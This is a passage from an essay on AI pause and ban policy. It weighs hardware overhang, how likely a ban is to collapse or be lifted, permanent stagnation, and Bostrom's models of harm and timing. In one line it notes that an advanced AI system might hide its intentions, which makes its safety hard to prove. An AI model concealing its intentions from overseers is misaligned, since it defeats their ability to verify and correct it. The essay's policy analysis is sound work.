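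Heninger also points to expectations for nuclear power. Reactors in the United States were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules drove costs up. Supporters hope that lighter rules would cut construction costs about tenfold, back to their old level. Nobody predicts that costs would drop to where the old trend would have taken them by now, about a million times lower. He concedes that the trend would probably have ended anyway.

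His survey includes many graphs, but very few of them show a pause that was imposed from outside and later ended while the main input kept improving. The land speed record does, and progress did accelerate there. Prohibition lacks the necessary data, and governments have not removed the nuclear rules. The survey is therefore good evidence that the conditions for an overhang rarely occur together, but much weaker evidence of what happens when they do.

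Heninger offers some reasons for this rarity. Governments seldom lift bans completely. He cites a study in which about 40% of the policies that voters narrowly approved in state referendums were still in force a century later. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, and the skilled people take longer to return than the investors. It also reduces demand for the technology's inputs. His point about the persistence of bans both supports and weakens the case for relinquishment, because a ban that never ends releases no overhang but makes permanent stagnation more likely.

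One reader proposed American warship building as a counterexample. From 1922 to 1936, the Washington Naval Treaty limited the fleets of the major naval powers. Aircraft kept improving in those years, from biplanes to faster monoplanes with more powerful engines. The reader counted a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one and calculated that the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold, from 7.3 at the start of World War II to 61.2 by 1945.

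Heninger looked into the case and found a similar pattern in figures for the American navy's total tonnage, and perhaps for Italy's, but not for the other great powers. He came to distrust the figures, which mixed warships with support ships and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thought that a navy's size mostly reflects how much its government wants to spend. A naval writer he consulted agreed, saying that with neither the treaties nor the war, the United States would not have had more than 30 full-sized carriers in 1945.

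The case is therefore poor evidence that unused technology had built up under the treaties, but it does show how quickly spending can rise. American military spending rose from about 2% of national output in 1940 to more than a third by the end of the war. Fear of a rival could likewise end a halt on AI and greatly increase spending on it at the same time, as in the table rows where the budget is 100 times larger.

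The same reader also replied to Heninger more generally, arguing that a lack of precedents proves little because countries rarely agree to pause an important technology. The reader thought it better to look at how AI development works. Its main bottleneck is computation, which will get cheaper for reasons unrelated to the forbidden AI, just as jet engines improved because air forces and airlines wanted them. Heninger had anticipated part of this argument, noting that fast cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, while AI is one of the largest markets for GPUs. But chipmakers also have many other customers, so a halt on AI would slow progress in computing without stopping it.

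The reader also pointed out that an overhang does not require AI to catch up to where it would have been without the halt. AI could progress unusually fast after the halt and still remain years behind, as in the ten-year calculation.

### Whether an overhang counts against a halt

Someone who mentions an overhang may mean that a halt would do net harm, or only that it would help less than its supporters think. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, separates these claims and disputes the stronger one. The claim of net harm is true only if most progress in making AI safe comes from studying models that are already close to superhuman, and the rebound after a halt is so fast that researchers end up with less useful time at each level of capability than they would have had without the halt.

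The essay disputes the second premise without addressing the first. A halt would reduce demand for nearly everything that advances AI, including chips, chip factories, research, and the tools for managing large training runs. It would also discourage people from entering the field. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so developers might need nearly as long to work through the overhang after a halt as they would have needed without one. A sharp jump would be less surprising if only one input had stopped while the others continued.

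The author also notes that people who value time with near-superhuman models often expect this final stage to last only a couple of years anyway. In a rebound, researchers would lose much of that time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, which the author thinks unlikely.

Critics questioned how much demand would fall, since people would still play games and use existing models. One critic thought investment in better hardware would take years to decline, and that students would avoid the field only if they expected a halt to last well beyond five years. Another accepted the argument for a halt on all AI research but thought a cap on the largest training runs was much more likely. This critic estimated that such a cap would leave 90% of the problem in place.

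They also disagreed about the chip shortage of 2023. The author thought it showed that manufacturers invest cautiously even in a boom and would be even more cautious if their biggest customers stopped buying. A critic blamed Nvidia's near-monopoly and physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories. The shortage of 2026 fits either explanation. But if those customers stopped buying, demand would probably fall enough to matter.

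The same critic calculated that a three-year pause could make the next training run about 32,000 times larger. The figure assumes three new generations of chips, each four times better, an equal gain from algorithms, and budgets that double every year. Together, these give 32-fold growth a year during the pause, more than twice the 15-fold used here for unrestricted development. If price-performance instead grows 1.4-fold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year and budgets still double, the increase is about 590-fold, or 2.4 years of unrestricted development. A short pause that left research, chipmaking and investors' confidence intact could therefore come close to the catch-up model, but a long, broad ban would not.

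Another reply to the objection is that a halt would leave the world with less computing power at any given date, because the AI boom has led companies to build more chip factories, data centres and power plants. A halt would widen the gap between existing hardware and the models that use it, but it would reduce the total hardware available for a dangerous system.

Suppose that a halt helps only by giving safety researchers more time, and that an overhang does harm only by making developers rush through the final stage before superintelligence. In the main example, a halt adds ten years of research and removes at most 1.6 years from the final stage. The halt does net harm only if a year of research in that stage is worth more than about six years of research during the halt. Otherwise, the overhang just makes the halt less helpful.

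If chips and algorithms improve as fast as before, the overhang could shorten the final stage by up to 5.3 years. A year in that stage would then need to be worth only about two years during the halt. But if the stage would have lasted only two years without the overhang, the overhang cannot remove more than two years, and a year in that stage would need to be worth five years during the halt.

Some safety researchers might accept a ratio of five or six, because they expect to learn far more from nearly superhuman models than from weaker ones. The comparison also assumes that people spend the halt preparing for its end, which is the plan under a conditional halt. But under permanent relinquishment, governments would have little reason to fund research on controlling systems they never intend to build, so the overhang could grow for decades with little safety research to offset it.

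## Whether a collapsed ban is worse than a permanent one

A ban on advanced AI can turn out in three ways. It can last, so that humanity never builds what it forbids. Its members can lift it on purpose, because they have decided that development is now safe enough or worth the risk. Or it can collapse, either because someone builds forbidden AI in spite of it or because members abandon it in a hurry to keep up with a rival. Some cases are hard to classify. A state that gives a year's notice and leaves is doing something between lifting the ban and breaking it, and governments might restore a ban after a breach. But if each ban is counted under its final outcome, the probabilities add up to one:

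P(lasts) + P(lifted) + P(collapses) = 1

Critics of a ban often fear both that it will last forever and that it will collapse. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists both among the ways a pause could do harm. A short moratorium might become permanent, or a pause might hold until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could govern it any more. A ban can't both last forever and collapse, so someone who gives it a 70% chance of lasting forever can give collapse at most a 30% chance. Evidence that cheaper computing will break a ban also makes permanent stagnation less likely.

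A ban cannot both collapse and last permanently, but the risk of either outcome is a reason to oppose a ban, because each adds to the expected harm.

### How likely each ending is

Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that each year a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing and a 1% chance of being lifted by its members. The chance that it is still in force after *t* years is 0.97^*t*, or about 5% after a century. Two-thirds of the bans that end do so by collapsing, so over the century about 63% of bans collapse, 32% are lifted and 5% survive.

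Constant risks leave out the effect of falling costs. Suppose instead that nobody ever lifts the ban, and that the yearly risk of collapse starts at 0.1% and grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year, so that it doubles about every seven years. The chance of lasting *t* years is then

exp(−0.01 × (e^(0.1*t*) − 1))

About 23% of such bans last 50 years and almost none last 100.

The yearly risk of collapse could also fall if inspectors improve and people grow used to the ban. If it starts at 2% and shrinks at a continuous rate of 5% a year, the risks of all future years add up to 0.4, which gives the ban about a 67% chance of never collapsing.

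| Yearly risk of collapse | In force after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 2%, with a 1% chance of lifting | 54% | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Starts at 0.1% and rises | 94% | 23% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| Starts at 2% and falls | 78% | 69% | 67% | 67% |

The ban with rising risk is certain to collapse, yet it has the best record of the three for the first twenty years. A generation of success would therefore be weak evidence that a ban was permanent. It would be more useful to know whether violations were getting cheaper and whether enforcement was keeping up.

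### Why a ban might last

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes several people who expect a lasting halt to AI to end badly. One is Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who helped draft MIRI's treaty). He thinks governments may well restrict advanced AI for a long time, and has put the chance that they will use rules with no fixed end date to delay it by more than ten years at 10–50%. He doesn't assume such rules would last forever.

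Matthew Barnett describes several routes to this outcome. Governments might ban advanced AI outright because they fear it, as many have banned human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary ban. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. Or they might allow advanced AI in principle but regulate it so heavily that nobody builds it.

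He also gives reasons to expect governments to extend a temporary ban by default. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, especially if the system might hide its intentions, so a rule requiring proof could keep the ban in force for decades. The overhang would grow during that time, making it look more dangerous to lift the ban. Fear of a sudden restart could therefore help keep a ban in place, but it would not stop anyone from defecting. In the steady example, if the yearly chance of lifting the ban fell from 1% to 0.25%, the share of bans that end in collapse would rise from two-thirds to 89%.

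Matthew Barnett doubts that ordinary regulation could hold for centuries. A country that broke the ban might become far richer than the rest of the world, and governments have failed to eliminate tax havens even though countries gain much less from being one. He also thinks that within a decade or so, continued progress could undo even a tenfold rise in hardware costs. He concludes that an indefinite pause would probably fail in the long run without a worldwide police state.

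This argument supports two opposite predictions. The ban would collapse without a police state, but a police state might sustain it through the surveillance needed to enforce it against small actors. Governments that found this much surveillance unacceptable could also end the ban, which would make a permanent one less likely.

*Muddling Along* disputes that a ban must either collapse or require a police state. Its main precedent is nuclear power in the United States, where ever stricter rules made new plants uneconomical for about 45 years. Innovation slowed in other countries too, and the plants they build today use designs from before 1970. The American economy kept growing, and enforcing the rules did not require an Orwellian government.

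The essay attributes this partly to the fact that most innovation comes from a few cities with skilled people, capital and reliable laws. If regulation crushes the industry in one of these cities, the work often stops instead of moving abroad. Russia and China approved vaccines sooner than Western countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. A country that openly ignored an AI ban might similarly fail to attract the people it needed. But copying is easier than inventing, so a ban would be much harder to maintain once someone had built the forbidden system.

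The essay acknowledges that AI researchers can work remotely, that software is easy to send across borders, and that advanced AI might make its owners very rich. It replies that countries can punish people for research done abroad and regulate hardware, and that politicians cannot easily distinguish the promises made for AI from the hype around other technologies. That last argument weakens as existing AI earns more money. The comparison with nuclear power is also limited, because reactors never became cheap enough for a small company to build one in secret.

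Most of the precedents in *Muddling Along* cover about 50 years, so they provide little evidence about permanence. The essay argues that for a ban to last a thousand years, each generation would have to persuade the next that it was worth keeping. A police state has the same problem, because it will not last if even its elite stops believing in it. On this account, a ban would last longest if people thought superintelligence was wrong or suicidal, because they would then have little wish to lift the ban even if it became safe to do so.

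A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay against pausing, notes that countries have mostly contained the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship. That record covers only states and only a few decades, but it shows that strong international controls do not always lead to tyranny.

Bostrom thinks a pause's chance of becoming permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it results from a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. The risk of permanence is greatest under a tightly enforced global ban, because development could not continue anywhere.

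Procrastination could also keep a global ban in force. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Whenever the date for resuming AI development arrived, governments might find the immediate danger more vivid than the distant benefits and postpone development again. This could happen even if each decision was reasonable for the people making it. Healthy middle-aged people might prefer to wait a few decades, but by then another healthy generation would be in charge, with the same reason to wait. Competition would normally end such delays, but a single international body with broad discretion could keep extending them.

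### Permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or anything else that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential for desirable development. In his earlier work he counts permanent stagnation as one form, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. He uses that term for nearly the greatest productivity and control over nature that are physically possible. People in such a world might live well, but the catastrophe would be the loss of what they and their descendants could otherwise have achieved.

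Whether a permanent ban on superintelligence would permanently limit humanity's development depends on what people could do without superintelligence. *Muddling Along* gives an optimistic forecast for such a world, in line with Aguirre's view. In that forecast, science, the economy and politics keep improving, and technologies such as fusion power and space colonisation could advance without AGI. If that is right, a ban might slow humanity's development without permanently limiting it.

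The comparison also depends on moral views. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus on* points out that nearly everyone has reason to prevent extinction, but the importance of preventing stagnation depends heavily on which future a person considers desirable. Someone who values a vast civilisation spread across the galaxy may see a permanent ban as almost as bad as extinction, while someone who mainly wants people to live decent lives on Earth may see little loss.

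A simple formula makes the disagreement more precise. Let a good future with superintelligence be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let *s* be the value of a future in which the ban lasts for ever. If *p* is the chance that a restart after collapse kills everyone, collapse is worse than permanence when

*p* > 1 − *s*

If stagnation preserves only 10% of the value, collapse is worse only if the restart has more than a 90% chance of causing extinction. If stagnation preserves 80%, any chance above 20% makes collapse worse.

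Bostrom's simplest model makes a version of this comparison that counts only years of life for people already alive. They have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. That makes *s* 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 3%, so a risky launch gives people more expected years than no launch if the chance of extinction is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, *s* would be 67% and the limit would fall to 33%.

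People who are certain enough of disaster have little reason to care how bad stagnation would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On that view, a ban that collapsed soon after it began would be worse than almost any stagnation. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They would therefore presumably think it best if the ban were someday lifted deliberately.

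The possibility of collapse can make a ban better or worse overall. Suppose that, in the steady example, bans that survive the century are permanent, and a restart kills everyone in 40% of collapses but only 10% of deliberate liftings. If stagnation is worth 0.1, the ban has an average value of 0.67, compared with 0.35 if every ban that collapses had lasted instead. If stagnation is worth 0.8, the values are 0.70 and 0.83, so the possibility of collapse makes the ban worse. These numbers are invented and leave out the harm from delay, but they show how two people who value stagnation differently could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a ban that might collapse is better than a permanent one.

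### How a restart after collapse differs from a planned one

If a ban collapses through defection, the first developer of advanced AI is someone who was prepared to break the ban. Bostrom warns that a pause could shift development to less scrupulous actors and less cooperative states. If members instead lift the ban on purpose, they can decide who may build advanced AI and under what rules, as in the single monitored project that MIRI's draft suggests.

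That developer is also likely to be unusually optimistic. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 30%, and 100 capable actors make independent estimates that are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lowest estimate will typically be about 5%. If each actor decides alone, the one with the lowest estimate has the strongest reason to go ahead, even though the others think the project is more dangerous. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A vote to lift the ban would depend on the views of many actors instead of the most optimistic one.

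*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* discusses a broader worry about who would restart AI, and summarises Leicht's argument that present conditions are unusually good because there is little unused computing power, several developers compete, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. On this view, a pause would exchange these conditions for ones left to chance. A reply in the same discussion, which seems to be Leicht's own, predicts that companies and governments would look for other routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones designed to escape detection. A small hidden project could then succeed, and today's favourable conditions would no longer apply.

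*Contra Leicht* disagrees with much of the argument. The comparison with a random hand assumes that a pause cannot improve the odds, but members of a ban could use the time to build joint institutions and agree on rules for resuming development. This reply works best for a planned restart, because after a collapse the members might have neither the time nor the authority to apply those rules.

Secrecy would also make a restart more dangerous. A secret project would expose itself if it asked outside experts to test its system, published its failures or warned others about them, all of which a legal developer can do. Its leaders may also fear an imminent inspection or foreign airstrike, which gives them a reason to use the system early. In one of Bostrom's models, developers repeatedly test an advanced system, launch it sooner if it passes and keep working on it if it fails. He stresses that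 the tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their plans.

An open collapse, in which several states resume at once, would bring back outside scrutiny but could start a race that leaves developers little time to stop and correct problems. A lone defector might have more time if nobody knew about the project and no rival was close. In this respect, a well-hidden restart could be safer than an open race, but only if the defector used the time to be careful.

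Bostrom argues that time matters most just after AGI becomes possible. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess at what will carry over. Once the real system exists, they could examine it and use it to help with the work, so he expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress. Progress would then return to roughly its earlier rate for several years, and finally become very slow.

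If he is right, how development restarts could matter more than how long the ban lasts. Members who lifted a ban deliberately could slow the restart by raising the limit in steps, and could pause for a year or two at the most productive stage. After a collapse, developers might rush through that stage, and decades of earlier research on weaker systems might not make up for the loss.

### Safety knowledge that survives the ban

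If a halt failed, the methods for understanding and controlling AI published during it would still be available to everyone, including a defector who wanted to survive. Governments might also have better computer security and more experience in supervising developers. In Gan's simulation, matched safety research reduced the chance of catastrophe during a pause by about a third.

These gains could outweigh the harm from a hurried restart. Suppose, for illustration, that research removes 2% of the remaining risk every year. After 40 years, the risk is 45% of its original level. Even if the haste and secrecy of a collapse then double the risk, it is still about 11% lower than it would have been without a ban. With these numbers, if the ban collapses before about 34 years, the restart is more dangerous than immediate development would have been.

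The break-even time depends heavily on the rate of progress. If research removes only 0.5% of the remaining risk each year, the ban must last about 138 years to offset a doubling. Slow progress is a particular danger under permanent relinquishment, because governments have little reason to fund this research. Critics of pauses also fear that researchers without access to stronger models would develop plausible but false theories. If a defector succeeded with a completely different kind of AI, much of the work on older systems might not apply.

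### Whether Bostrom's harms are only those of a failed pause

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They are of different kinds, which matters for the usual reply from supporters of a pause.

Several of the harms come from a pause with gaps. Badly written rules could slow useful products without reducing the real dangers. An exemption for national security could move AI into military projects with less oversight and more emphasis on destruction. Development could continue in secret or in countries outside the agreement, and accusations of cheating could cause conflict. Once the pause ended, AI could advance explosively because of the accumulated chips and algorithms. Leicht similarly argues that a "second best" pause, adopted by one country and without measures such as export controls, is more likely than a good one and worse than no pause.

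A pause that worked would cause other harms. People might become poorer and more pessimistic, and fight harder over limited resources. They would be exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced, including those from existing AI. The authorities that enforced the pause could become oppressive, and the pause could become permanent.

The campaign could also backfire. If a pause came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse another when they needed one. If campaigners failed and no catastrophe followed, people might stop believing their warnings. Talk of AI's enormous power could intensify competition between states, some activists could turn to violence, and companies could respond by pushing safety researchers aside.

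Supporters reply that many of these describe a failed pause. In their view, a real one would cover all countries, stop progress in chips and algorithms as well as training, and end only when there was broad agreement that it was safe to resume development. Existing AI would stay in use, so society could keep adapting to it. They add that the world was prosperous before anyone was close to AGI, and that governments control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without a global dictatorship.

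The reply is right that the harms of a leaky pause do not count against an airtight one. But governments can only attempt a ban, and they must decide before they know whether it will succeed. If an attempt has a 60% chance of becoming a leaky pause, the decision should count those harms at 60% of their full weight. Bostrom puts his list under the "theory of second best" because the ideal timing may be unattainable, and trying to achieve it could make matters worse.

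A failed pause can be worse than a successful one and still be better than a race. The reply therefore shifts some of the burden of proof to opponents, who need to compare a failed pause with what would have happened without any pause. Bostrom does not make this comparison in his list. He also mentions possible benefits of an unsuccessful campaign, such as more funding for safety research and more serious preparation for AGI.

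The reply is weakest against the risk that the pause becomes permanent. Supporters want to end the pause only when there is a consensus that it is safe to do so, but people might never agree that this condition has been met. A perfectly enforced ban removes the danger of collapse, but then only its members can prevent stagnation.

### Whether the fear of stagnation limits itself

Falling computing costs make permanent stagnation less likely, but they do so by allowing a restart that could be dangerous. Whether this is an improvement depends on how *p* compares with 1 − *s*.

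This reassurance no longer holds if enforcement is strong enough. Restrictions on research and chips might keep costs high until silicon reached its physical limits, and later inspectors might have better tools than today's. The yearly risk of collapse could then fall towards zero, as in the example where two-thirds of bans never collapse. A coalition with that much control could also resist pressure to lift the ban. If enforcement can work this well, permanent stagnation is a serious possibility.

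A temporary ban can also do great harm. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 6.2 billion would die during a century-long ban, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. In his model, everyone has the same yearly risk of death, so 29% of people alive at the start would survive for 50 years and 8% for a century. In reality the risk rises with age, so hardly anyone who was an adult at the start would live to see a century-long ban end.

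Bostrom also calculates how long existing people should want to wait, if AGI could be launched at once. In his basic model, the best delay is

*t* = ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] ÷ *r*

Here *p*₀ is the chance of extinction from an immediate launch, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, set at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If *p*₀ is 20%, the best delay is at most about 3 years, whatever the value of *r*. The maximum is about 10 years if *p*₀ is 50%, and 32 years if it is 95%. Delays of a century make sense in this model only if an immediate launch would almost certainly cause extinction and safety work makes very little progress. Discounting later years of life can lengthen the best delay, while a much better life after AGI can shorten it.

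The result depends on counting only the interests of people alive today. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A deliberate decision to lift a ban could include a vote on this, whereas a defector would impose the risk on everyone without asking.

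Bostrom acknowledges part of this in a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he explains that he had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk but set this aside to keep the paper from growing longer. Anyone judging which timing is best overall would therefore have to consider other factors.

If future generations count as much as people alive today, a century's delay matters far less. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. At that rate, a century-long ban would justify its delay if it reduced the risk by 0.00001 percentage points. But a ban that collapsed and led to a more dangerous restart would increase the risk, so it would fail this test however short it was.
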